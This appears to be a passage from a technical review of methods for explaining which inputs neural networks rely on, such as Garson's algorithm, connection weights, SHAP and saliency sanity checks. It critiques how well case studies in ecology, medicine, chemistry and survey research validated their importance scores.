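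$$c = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the successful nest has the higher prediction}}{n_1\,n_0}$$

Suppose three successful nests have predictions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed nests have 0.5 and 0.3. These nests form six pairs of one success and one failure, and the successful nest has the higher prediction in five of them, so the c-index is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the network tends to rank failed nests above successful ones. The index is essentially the same as the AUC used in the spider study. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

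### A blackbird model that failed its test

Özesmi and colleagues use a network for red-winged blackbirds to illustrate the need for independent data. Its c-index was 0.746 on the training data, 0.663 after a bootstrap correction and 0.511 on an independent data set.

*Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications*, a 2006 companion study by Özesmi, Tan and colleagues, evidently describes the same network in more detail. The study used 294 nests surveyed at Clarkes Pond in Connecticut in 1969 and 1970 to predict whether any young left the nest. The five inputs were vegetation durability, nest height, water depth, and the distances to open water and to the edge of the marsh. On independent data from All Saints Marsh, about 15 km away, the c-index was 0.47 in 1969 and 0.53 in 1970.

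For the correction, they trained the network 150 times on a random 66 per cent of the nests. Each time they calculated the c-index on those nests and on the whole data set, and took the difference as a measure of optimism. Subtracting the average difference, 0.083, from 0.746 gives 0.663.

This correction is probably too small, because two-thirds of the nests in the whole data set had also been used for training. If pairs with one familiar and one new nest score halfway between pairs of familiar nests and pairs of new nests, the difference is only a third of the gap between familiar and new nests. The full gap would then be about 0.25, which puts the c-index for new nests in Clarkes Pond at about 0.50. This rough estimate suggests that the network may never have predicted well, even in Clarkes Pond. Calculating the c-index only on the nests left out of each training run would have tested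 this directly.

The c-index of 0.511 from All Saints Marsh also has some uncertainty. With 231 nests, of which about 64 per cent succeeded, its standard error is about 0.04, so the result is compatible with weak predictive ability but hardly with a c-index of 0.663.

Interpreting such a network will produce correct statements about its formula. Nest height, for example, has a relevance of 48 per cent. But the formula ranks the nests at All Saints Marsh no better than guessing, so the score is not evidence that nest height matters to blackbirds there. The score may reflect a relationship peculiar to Clarkes Pond or a coincidence in the training data. Özesmi, Tan and colleagues think differences between the marshes are the more likely explanation. Predators took 45 to 47 per cent of the nests at Clarkes Pond but 11 to 16 per cent at All Saints, and the network had no input for predators.

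How a network was chosen also affects how to read its sensitivity curves. Over ten random starts, networks with 20 hidden units had an average c-index of 0.82 (0.74 after correction), compared with 0.77 (0.70 after correction) for networks with four. Özesmi, Tan and colleagues chose four because the network was simpler, varied less between starts (a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.03), and had sensitivity curves that made more sense given what was known about the birds. The first two reasons are good ones, but the third means that any later agreement between the curves and earlier research is partly a result of the selection.

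### Exchanging models between Ohio and Connecticut

The companion study used a second network, trained to predict where blackbirds nest in two Lake Erie marshes in Ohio, Darr and Stubble Patch. It had six inputs, including plant stem density, which the first network lacked. Özesmi, Tan and colleagues tested each network on the other region's marshes, and did the same with logistic models, which are networks with no hidden layer. The table gives the c-indices, with training results in brackets.

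| Marsh and year | Clarkes Pond network | Clarkes Pond logistic model | Lake Erie network | Lake Erie logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkes Pond 1969 | (0.75) | (0.63) | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Clarkes Pond 1970 | (0.75) | (0.63) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| All Saints 1969 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| All Saints 1970 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Darr 1995 | 0.54 | 0.60 | (0.75) | (0.71) |
| Darr 1996 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
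| Stubble Patch 1995 | 0.70 | 0.62 | (0.75) | (0.71) |
| Stubble Patch 1996 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Only three of the networks' twelve tests gave a c-index above 0.6. Exchanging data between the regions was a severe test because the outcome also changed, with one network predicting where birds would nest and the other whether their young would survive. The Connecticut data also lacked stem densities, so the Lake Erie network received the average Lake Erie density for every nest. It also received nest heights in place of stem heights, which were about 50 cm greater.

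These substitutions can't explain the differences between years. The Lake Erie network scored 0.69 at Clarkes Pond in 1969 and 0.47 a year later. It relied mainly on distance to open water, and nests near open water did better in 1969 but worse in 1970. At Darr, marsh wren nests rose from 5 in 1995 to 28 in 1996, and the wrens occupied the deepest and most central parts of the marsh. The blackbirds had to nest elsewhere, and a network without an input for wrens could not predict that shift.

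The logistic models did about as well as the networks on new data. Averaged over the six tests in the table, the Clarkes Pond network scored 0.53 and the logistic model 0.60, although the network had scored much higher in training. For Lake Erie, the network averaged 0.55 and the logistic model 0.54. So there is little reason to trust the interactions that Özesmi, Tan and colleagues found in the Clarkes Pond diagram, for instance that nests in less durable vegetation succeed more often if they are high up and over deep water.

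The networks' explanations differ as much as their predictions.

| Relevance (%) | Clarkes Pond network | Lake Erie network |
|---|---|---|
| Nest or stem height | 48.2 | 4.6 |
| Water depth | 24.7 | 6.5 |
| Distance to open water | 13.9 | 45.1 |
| Vegetation durability | 11.2 | 19.2 |
| Distance to edge | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| Stem density | not used | 13.5 |

Özesmi, Tan and colleagues point out that distance to open water and vegetation durability are among the top four inputs in both networks, but two is the smallest overlap possible. The networks share five inputs. Four of these are in the top four for Clarkes Pond and three are in the top four for Lake Erie, so at least two must be in both. Across all five shared inputs, the rank correlation is −0.6, so inputs ranked high in one network tend to rank low in the other.

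The curves agree somewhat better. Both networks predict more nests or more success in deeper water and further from the edge. The water depth result has independent support, because other field studies have reported the same pattern and predators find it harder to reach nests over deep water. Earlier studies disagree about nest height, with some finding that higher nests do better and others that lower ones do, so almost any curve for it would match some published result.

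Relevances, diagrams, profile curves and slopes do not use the observed outcomes, so they stay the same when a network fails a test on independent data. An analyst can calculate permutation importance on the independent data, because it compares predictions with observed outcomes. The Clarkes Pond network ordered the nests at All Saints Marsh no better than chance, so shuffling nest height there could hardly have made its predictions worse, and the importance score would probably have been close to zero.

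## Use of the methods in other sciences

The ecologists' methods need only a trained network and its inputs, so other sciences could adopt them unchanged. *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, a 2025 study of single leukaemia cells, used Garson's algorithm and the profile method through NeuralNetTools. *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex*, a 2025 study of Crohn's disease, applied Garson's algorithm to a clinical classifier. Some applications also test the methods by comparing their results with a reference, such as an established linear model or an answer known from physics.

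### Comparing the scores with regression coefficients

Metabolomics studies the small molecules, or metabolites, in samples such as blood and urine. Its standard model, partial least squares, combines the metabolites into a few weighted sums, called latent variables, and predicts the outcome from them. A network with linear hidden units has the same structure, with hidden units in place of latent variables. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, used this parallel to pair each network score with a familiar statistic.

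The connection-weight score corresponds to the regression coefficient, which in partial least squares is also a sum of products of two weights. They paired Garson's algorithm with the projection score:

$$\mathrm{VIP}_i = \sqrt{M\,\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^2\,S_k}{\sum_k S_k}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of metabolites, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of metabolite $i$ in latent variable $k$, and $S_k$ is the variation in the outcome that this latent variable explains.

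The main data were measurements of 52 metabolites in the urine of 43 people with gastric cancer and 40 healthy people. On test data, the linear model, with two latent variables, had an AUC of 0.89, and the network, with two logistic hidden units, had an AUC of 0.90. The connection-weight scores correlated with the regression coefficients at 0.85, and Garson's scores correlated with the projection scores at 0.75.

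To find out which metabolites mattered, Mendez and colleagues retrained both models on 100 bootstrap samples and kept the metabolites whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero. This gave 23 metabolites for the linear model and 25 for the network, with 17 in common. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 11, so the models agreed more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

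They take the similarity as a sign that both network scores are valid, but it is weaker evidence than that because the network predicted no better than the linear model and had probably learned much the same linear relation. If so, the connection-weight score should resemble a regression coefficient. The lower agreement for Garson's algorithm may come partly from the version they used, in which the output weights cancel. That version counts both hidden units equally, whereas the projection score gives more weight to the latent variable that explains more.

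When the relation is clearly nonlinear, a variable's connection-weight score can have the opposite sign to the effect found by other methods, as in the enzyme network from the dye-removal study by Ding and colleagues. On the test part of their 75 measurements, linear regression had an $R^2$ of 0.57, a random forest 0.76 and the network 0.95. The regression coefficient for the dye's concentration was −12.7, and the network's profile curves also fell as the concentration rose, but the dye's connection-weight score was +10.2.

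The published weights explain the contradiction. The positive score comes from one path with a weight of 17.2, through the same dominant, nearly flat hidden unit that inflated the enzyme ratio's score. At the lowest dye concentration, with the other inputs in the middle of their ranges and logistic hidden units, this path adds only 0.41 to the slope of the output total. Another path has a weight of −3.5, but its hidden unit is on the steepest part of the curve, so it contributes −0.88. The slope is therefore negative although the path weights sum to a positive score, so the score alone gives the wrong direction for the dye's effect.

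### Larger networks and repeated training

Kantidakis, Putter and colleagues (2020), in *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, used far more data than any of the ecological studies, with records of 62,294 patients in the United States and 97 predictors chosen from more than 600 variables. The network received each patient's record once for every year of observation, with the year as an additional input, and estimated the probability $h_k$ that the transplant would fail or the patient would die in year $k$. The probability of surviving to year $t$ with a working transplant is $\prod_{k \le t}(1-h_k)$.

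Kantidakis and colleagues compared two neural networks with a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times. One network had a single hidden layer of 85 units. The other had two hidden layers of 110 units each, so they extended Garson's algorithm to handle the second layer. Both networks were slightly more accurate than the Cox model, with an integrated Brier score of 0.180 compared with 0.183. This score averages the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities over ten years.

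The Cox model and both networks ranked a previous liver transplant first. Nine of the 12 highest-ranked inputs in the one-layer network were also in the Cox model's top 12, compared with seven for the two-layer network. The Cox model gives more information about each input. For example, it estimates that a previous transplant raises the risk of failure or death by 60 per cent. Garson's algorithm gives a previous transplant 3.5 per cent of the total importance in the one-layer network, but does not show whether it raises or lowers the risk.

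When Kantidakis and colleagues reran the networks, the importance scores were stable with one hidden layer and quite unstable with two, although the networks predicted equally well. They suggest that the two-layer network had too many weights. It had 26,621 weights and biases, compared with 11,136 in the one-layer network, so more combinations of them could produce the same predictions.

Their random forest, scored by permutation importance, ranked the donor's age first and a previous transplant second. Kantidakis and colleagues attribute such differences to the forest's known preference for continuous variables. The two scores also measure different things. The weight on a yes-or-no input reflects how much a condition affects the prediction for a patient who has it. Shuffling that input changes its value for a share $2p(1-p)$ of patients, where $p$ is the share with the condition. If $p$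 is 5 per cent, shuffling changes the value for fewer than one patient in ten, so a rare but serious condition can rank lower by permutation importance than by weight.

Importance scores can be unstable even in networks with a single hidden layer. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, de Oña and Garrido (2014) analysed interviews with 858 bus passengers in Granada, who had rated 12 aspects of the service from 0 to 10. They trained 50 networks with six hidden units and applied four methods to each. Under the partial derivative method, the relative importance of any aspect could range from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the starting weights. The importance of frequency of service was steadier under the profile method and never fell below 70 per cent.

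When averaged over the 50 networks, the results of the four methods gave similar rankings, which also matched earlier analyses of the same survey with other techniques. Averaging therefore removed much of the noise from the starting weights, but agreement on one survey can't show that the ranking would hold for other passengers.

Radon seeps from the rock at the Canfranc Underground Laboratory, beneath the Pyrenees, and can contaminate detectors during maintenance. Physicists there want to forecast its level so they can open the detectors when it is low. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*, reduced seven years of readings to 383 weekly medians. Their best network had 55 hidden units and predicted each week's median from the previous 12.

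Over ten runs, the network's root mean squared error averaged 10.51, compared with 11.42 for a forecast that repeats the previous week's value. The mean absolute error improved by only about 1 per cent, from 8.40 to 8.28. Even this comparison favours the network, because its size was chosen as the best of 969 combinations on the same test data. Both Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight score ranked the previous week's value as the most important input. That is plausible, since the forecasts look like the observed series shifted by one week.

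The evidence on earlier weeks is less clear. In their results, Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes report that Garson's algorithm gives fairly high importance to the first five weeks, and that the connection-weight score drops more sharply. In their conclusion, they instead write that the connection-weight score found the first five weeks relevant. The first account is easier to explain, because weights left over from the random start add a similar amount to every input's share under Garson's algorithm, while many of them cancel in the connection-weight score, which is a signed sum.

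The radon network also used rectified linear hidden units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The slope of such a unit is either 1 or 0. With a plain sum as the output, the slope for an input is therefore the sum of its path weights through the units that are active that week:

$$s_i = \sum_{j:\,z_j>0} v_{ij}\,w_j$$

The connection-weight score adds the paths through all 55 units, including any that are inactive, so it equals the slope only in weeks when every unit is active.

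### Rankings that random weights could produce

Engineers strengthen old concrete by gluing tapes of steel-reinforced polymer to its surface. In *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites*, Kekez and Krzywoń (2022) used 328 published laboratory tests to predict the force at which the tape comes off. Their network had 11 inputs and 21 hidden units. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured forces, compared with 0.76 for the best of 20 existing design formulas. The formulas had not been fitted to these tests, which gave the network an advantage.

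Garson's algorithm ranked the stiffness of the tape and the width of the concrete block highest, and the length of the bond lowest. Kekez and Krzywoń concluded that all the inputs were important and that none could be left out. But the shares calculated from their published weights range only from 6.9 to 11.5 per cent, and equal shares would be 9.1 per cent. Replacing all 231 input weights with random numbers from a single normal distribution would typically give shares from about 7 to 11 per cent. The scores are therefore no evidence that one input matters more than another, or that every input matters, as a randomisation test would have shown.

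The high rank of the block's width is especially doubtful. Of the 320 tests in the paper's summary of its sources, 293 used blocks 200 mm wide, 12 used blocks of 191 mm and 15 used blocks of 100 mm. After scaling from 0 to 1, the input was therefore 0.91 or 1 in all but 15 tests. It was almost a constant, so the data do little to determine its weight. Kekez and Krzywoń themselves suspect that the low variability explains the result.

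A similar problem affects a much larger study of happiness. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (Hu, Song and Peng, 2026) analysed 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan. Residents rated their happiness and 54 aspects of their surroundings, which the researchers grouped into eight categories. In ten-fold cross-validation, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for linear regression, so there was good reason to use a network.

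Hu and colleagues report that "healthy and comfortable" surroundings matter most, with 25.6 per cent of total importance, followed by safety with 17.7 per cent. Each category's share is the sum of its questions' shares, so categories with more questions tend to score higher.

| Category | Questions | Share of importance (%) | Share of questions (%) | Average importance per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
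| Healthy and comfortable | 13 | 25.6 | 24.1 | 1.97 |
| Safety | 9 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 1.96 |
| Ecology | 7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 1.67 |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | 7 | 11.4 | 13.0 | 1.62 |
| Transport | 7 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 1.55 |
| Neat and orderly | 4 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 2.21 |
| Cityscape | 3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 2.35 |
| Innovation | 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1.73 |

The first category leads almost entirely because it has 13 questions. Cityscape, seventh by total importance, has the highest average per question. Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend policies based on the ranking and describe their analysis as a move towards "causal explanation". Their data come from one survey in which the same people rated their happiness and their surroundings, so a cheerful person may have rated both highly.

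### Formulas printed under Garson's name

The happiness study also prints an unusual formula for Garson's algorithm. Its numerator is

$$\sum_i W_{ij}\,\mathrm{sign}(W_{ij}) = \sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and the denominator is based on the squares of the same weights. Both accepted forms first give each input a share of every hidden unit. This formula instead adds up all the inputs to one hidden unit, so it gives a score for the hidden unit and none for the inputs. In the three-input example network, it would produce one number for A and one for B, but nothing for $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$.

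Swapping $i$ and $j$ would not fix the formula. Doubling all the weights of an input still wouldn't raise its score, because the denominator would grow at least as fast as the numerator. The formula also leaves out the output weights. Hu and colleagues report a percentage for each question, so their program presumably used a different calculation.

*Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, a 2025 chemistry paper, uses another variant. It multiplies each input's share of a hidden unit by the output weight, as in the version that retains that weight, but keeps the weight's sign. The result therefore depends on how the network is written. For the example network, the formula gives the usual 67.5, 22.5 and 10 per cent. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of hidden unit B leaves every prediction the same but changes the output weights to 1 and −1.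 The formula divides by the sum of the output weights, which is now zero, so the scores are undefined.

Authors may have made these mistakes because they worked from other people's descriptions. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes note that Garson's original article was unavailable and that they relied on later papers. The output weight cancels in their formula, as it does in the formulas in the metabolomics and concrete studies.

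### How often the studies checked their scores

The table shows which checks the six main studies report for their importance scores.

| Study | Retraining | Interval or test for the scores | Regression for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolomics | 100 bootstrap samples | 95% intervals | Partial least squares |
| Liver transplants | Several reruns | None | Cox model |
| Radon | 10 runs | Range over the runs | None, but a repeat-last-value forecast |
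| Bond strength | None | None | None, but 20 design formulas |
| Dye removal | None | None | Linear regression |
| Happiness | None for the scores | None | Linear regression |

Only the metabolomics study has all three. Four of the six studies compared their network with a regression model, but mainly to show that the network was at least as accurate. The six studies were chosen as examples, so they can't show how common these checks are in the applied literature.

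Recent survey research in psychology and tourism often combines a network with a structural equation model, a set of linear equations that link the survey's variables. *When chatbots are perceived as “understanding”* (2026) reports average errors over ten networks, each with a different random division of the data. *The association between coaching behaviors and athlete burnout among college athletes* (2026) gives one training error and one test error, and treats their similarity as a sign of stable performance. Similar errors are little evidence that the importance scores would stay the same if the network were retrained.

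In both studies, the network received only the predictors that were significant in the linear equations. This choice works against the stated purpose of finding nonlinear effects, because a predictor with a purely U-shaped effect would probably fail the linear test and be excluded.

*Immersive experience scene quality and Environmental Resilience Support*, a 2026 tourism study, is more careful, using ten-fold cross-validation and treating the importance values only as "model-specific predictive rankings". *Antiparasitic Veterinary Drugs* (2026) compares five networks, kept from 1,000, with linear models that use the same inputs. Its importance score divides the squared error without an input by the squared error with it, so a value of 1 or less suggests that the network does not need that input.

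### When the methods transfer well

The methods are easiest to check when there are few inputs and each has a clear meaning. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) describes a sensor that produces one peak of electric current for each of two similar pollutants. A network estimates both concentrations from the two peaks. For each concentration, Garson's algorithm ranked that pollutant's own peak as the more important input, as a chemist would expect. This is an easy test, since random rankings would get both right a quarter of the time, but most applications have no known answer to check the rankings against.

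Inputs also need comparable scales and enough variation. The bus passengers rated every aspect of the service from 0 to 10, and the radon network's inputs were all past values of one series, so their weights were easy to compare. Mendez and colleagues took logarithms of their metabolite concentrations and then standardised them. The concrete study shows that rescaling cannot add information about an input that hardly varies.

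The amount of data matters relative to the size of the network. The next table leaves out biases and counts each transplant patient once.

| Network | Weights | Training cases | Cases per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus survey | 78 | about 600 | 7.7 |
| Liver transplants, one hidden layer | 11,050 | 41,530 | 3.8 |
| Dye removal | 24 | fewer than 75 | about 3 at most |
| Liver transplants, two hidden layers | 26,400 | 41,530 | 1.6 |
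| Bond strength | 252 | about 260 | 1.0 |
| Metabolomics | 106 | about 55 | 0.5 |
| Radon | 715 | about 265 | 0.4 |

None of these studies has the ten cases per weight that the textbook rule of thumb requires, but the ratio of cases to weights does not predict which scores will be reliable. The bus survey has the highest ratio, yet its rankings changed greatly from one network to the next. This is probably in part because passengers who are happy with the service tend to rate everything highly, so a network can divide importance among the ratings in many ways. The metabolomics network had only half a case per weight, but its scores agreed fairly well with the linear model's.

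## Deeper networks and newer explanation methods

Some ecologists now use networks far larger than those of the 1990s. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) predicted where two groups of aquatic insects occur from drone images. Their largest network has about 23.5 million weights and biases. Profiles, perturbation and permutation importance need only a network's predictions, so they work with any number of layers, although larger networks and more inputs increase the computing time. Extra layers cause more problems for scores that use the weights.

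### Connection weights through several layers

Relevance uses only the weights that leave the inputs, so it omits more of the network with each added layer. Greenwell and colleagues mention a score by Gedeon, similar to Garson's, that stops at the second hidden layer for simplicity and speed. The connection-weight score extends to any number of layers. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, calculate it backwards from the output, which starts with a score of 1:

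$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad C = W^{(1)}W^{(2)}\cdots W^{(L)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the score of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $W^{(1)}$ to $W^{(L)}$ are the tables of weights between successive layers. The product adds up the path weights over every route from an input to the output. Koenen and Wright point out that it leaves out all biases and activation functions (the curves applied by the hidden units).

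These omissions matter most for rectified linear units, which switch off when their total is negative. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$
$$h_3=\max(0,\,h_1-h_2), \qquad h_4=\max(0,\,4h_2-5), \qquad \hat{y}=h_3+2h_4$$

Working backwards gives $h_3$ a score of 1 and $h_4$ a score of 2. The score is then 1 for $h_1$ and $-1 + 4\times 2 = 7$ for $h_2$, so the input scores are $1+7=8$ for $x_1$ and $1-7=-6$ for $x_2$. But $h_2$ can never exceed 1, so $h_4$ is always off, and the prediction is $x_2$ plus the smaller of the two inputs.

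| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight score | 8 | −6 |
| Slope where $x_1 > x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Slope where $x_1 < x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The score ranks the inputs in the wrong order and gives $x_2$ the wrong sign. If the bias of $h_4$ were 0 instead of −5, the slopes where $x_1 > x_2$ would be exactly 8 and −6. The score is the same for both networks because it leaves out the bias. Garson's shares, multiplied through the layers in the same way, come to 50 per cent for each input in both networks.

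The problem grows with depth. If each unit is active at half the sites, independently of the others, a path through two hidden layers is active at a quarter of the sites, and a path through ten at about one in a thousand. The connection-weight score still counts every path in full at every site.

### Slopes, and inputs with no fixed meaning

The partial derivative method has no such difficulty, because the chain rule simply adds one factor per layer. If the output is a plain sum, the slopes at site $x$ are

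$$s(x) = W^{(1)}D^{(1)}(x)\,W^{(2)}D^{(2)}(x)\cdots W^{(L)}$$

where $D^{(l)}(x)$ holds the slopes of the activation functions in hidden layer $l$, which are 1 or 0 for rectified linear units. The formula is exact at any depth (except where a unit's total is exactly zero), and replacing every $D$ by 1s gives the connection-weight score.

Image networks are difficult to interpret because an individual input has no fixed meaning. The insect networks receive patches of 128 by 128 pixels in seven bands, or 114,688 inputs. A tree can stand anywhere in a patch, and de la Brosse and colleagues also flipped and rotated patches during training, so a given pixel does not consistently represent trees, water or anything else. Its average score over all patches would have no ecological meaning. The same is true of the thousandth sample in a sound recording. Koenen and Wright make this argument about pixels,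 whose importance depends more on neighbouring pixels than on exact position. Most methods developed for deep networks therefore explain one prediction at a time.

### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

The simplest of these methods, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the input's value at the site. It is closest to the partial derivative method, but its results are in the units of the prediction, so converting an input from metres to kilometres doesn't change them. However, the results do depend on the input's zero point. If a prediction rises by 0.1 per degree, a temperature of 10 °C contributes 1.0, but the same temperature recorded as 283 kelvin contributes 28.3.

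Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the prediction and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides what it has received, $R_j$, among the units that feed it:

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal from unit $i$, and $z_j$ is the total at unit $j$, including its bias. This resembles Garson's algorithm, which also divides each unit into shares, but it keeps the signs and uses the actual signals at one site. However, the shares can become very large when $z_j$ is close to zero, and part of the prediction can be assigned to the biases instead of the inputs.

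Shapley values come from comparing predictions with and without each input. With $M$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of the other inputs, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only those inputs are known. This is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the prediction when input $i$ is added.

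The next table shows the results of applying the three methods to the earlier three-input network at the site where $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$. The network predicts 0.52 there. The Shapley calculation sets unknown inputs to 0.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1.14 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Relevance propagation | −0.79 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Shapley values | −0.50 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.52 |

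All three methods give $x_1$ a clear effect here, whereas its connection-weight score is zero. They give $x_3$ an effect of zero because its value is 0, although its slope at this site is −0.79. Only the last two methods divide up the whole prediction (apart from rounding). Their shares still differ because $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, and an interaction can reasonably be divided in more than one way.

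Another method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the site, then multiplies by the distance. For $\hat{y}=\tanh(10x)$, the slope at $x=1$ is practically zero, so the slope alone misses the effect of $x$. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives $x$ a contribution of 1, which is the whole prediction. The result depends on the baseline, and Koenen and Wright advise using subject knowledge to choose it.

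Shapley values can also divide a model's accuracy among its inputs, which makes them a refinement of the old stepwise methods. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and equal effects, the first input added lowered the error by 3.61 and the second by 0.19. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1.90, so the order no longer matters. But if the response depends on the first input alone, the second still receives about 40 per cent of the credit, because it predicts well when the first is missing.

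### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot, the average curve behind the importance score of Greenwell and colleagues, is a version of the profile method. Its height at value $v$ of input $i$ is

$$\bar{f}_i(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{y}\big(v,\,x_{n,-i}\big)$$

Here $x_{n,-i}$ stands for the other inputs at site $n$, which keep their observed values. This avoids the profile method's artificial settings, such as every other input at its minimum, but it still produces unrealistic combinations, like a mountain stream's gradient with lowland temperatures.

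Averaging can also hide an interaction. Individual conditional expectation curves avoid this by showing one curve per site, so the humps and troughs of $x_1$ in the three-input network remain visible even when their average is flat. They are similar to the profile method's several curves, but hold the other inputs at each site's observed values instead of at chosen levels.

Summarising the curves as a number is less reliable. Greenwell and colleagues also fitted boosted trees on the test function described earlier and calculated Friedman's H-statistic, a measure of interaction based on partial dependence. The H-statistic ranked two pairs of useless inputs highest and missed the one real interaction, which their own measure detected.

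### Shuffled labels and random weights

For an image, these methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed to a prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one check, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In the other, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back.

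Guided backpropagation, a version of the slope method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. Plain slopes changed substantially, as they should. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomised, but the signs no longer agreed with the original map. Multiplying by the input copies some of the picture into the explanation, so a map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network.

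The label check and Olden and Jackson's response randomisation test both shuffle the response, but for different purposes. Ecologists assume the score is valid and use many shuffles to find out how large it can be by chance. Adebayo and colleagues test the explanation method itself, and a single network trained on shuffled labels can be enough to expose a method that ignores the labels. They credit the idea to work showing that deep networks can memorise random labels.

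Relevance and the version of Garson's algorithm in which the output weight cancels would also have failed the random-weight check, because neither changes when random numbers replace the output weights.

Later work has adopted and qualified the checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight check depend on the images and the task. In new tasks with several objects per image, guided backpropagation and plain slopes both passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both checks to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the random-weight check as a routine test of a new method. Passing shows only that a map responds to the weights or labels, and such a map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

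### Artificial inputs and the false discovery rate

The response randomisation test requires hundreds of retrained networks, which is rarely affordable for deep ones. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, leave the response alone and add artificial inputs that are known to be useless. Their procedure, SurvNet, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original and artificial inputs together.
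2. Score every input and remove the lowest-scoring ones.
3. Use the artificial inputs that remain to estimate how many useless original inputs also remain.
4. Retrain from the current weights, and repeat until the estimated false discovery rate is low enough.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of useless inputs among those selected. If 2 of 20 selected inputs are useless, the share is 0.1. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than the corrections described earlier, which limit the chance of even one false positive, but it is more practical with hundreds of inputs.

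Song and Li tested SurvNet on four kinds of simulated data with 784 inputs, 64 of them relevant. Three kinds had 10,000 observations, and the fourth, which had correlated pixels, used images of handwritten zeros. The target rate was 0.1, and the results are averages over 25 simulations.

| Simulated data | Relevant inputs found, of 64 | Actual false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, classes differ in mean | 61.9 | 0.105 |
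| Correlated pixels, classes differ in mean | 59.4 | 0.107 |
| Classes differ only in variance | 23.0 | 0.114 |
| Curved effects and interactions | 64.0 | 0.097 |

The rates are close to the target, even in the third case, where SurvNet missed most of the relevant inputs and an ordinary t-test found only 0.2 of them on average. SurvNet also avoids one fault of the response randomisation test, because it compares the artificial inputs with the real ones in a network that still fits the real response.

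Correlated habitat variables could cause more trouble than the correlated pixels did. Song and Li assigned the images to classes at random before altering 64 pixels, so no useless pixel was related to the class on its own. But if altitude tracks water temperature, it is related to trout density even if it has no further effect. An artificial input has no such relation, so altitude could easily outscore it and count as a discovery. Few river surveys also have close to 10,000 observations.

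### What ecologists use now

Shapley values, usually approximated by a method called SHAP, are now common in species distribution models, which predict where a species occurs. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals spatially divergent effects of global change on mammals* calculates each variable's contribution for every cell of a map, so the explanation can differ from place to place. The 2025 study *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?* applies SHAP to the pixels of egg photographs.

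The older methods are also still used, sometimes under new names. *Climate and Land‐Use Change May Reshape the Biogeography of Freshwater Crabs*, a 2026 study of China, combines SHAP with permutation importance and "partial dependence" curves. It draws those curves by varying one input while holding the others at their medians, which is the profile method with a single level. *Balancing High Densities and Conservation Targets to Optimise Koala Management Strategies* (2026) does the same with the other variables at their means. A single curve of this kind cannot show an interaction.

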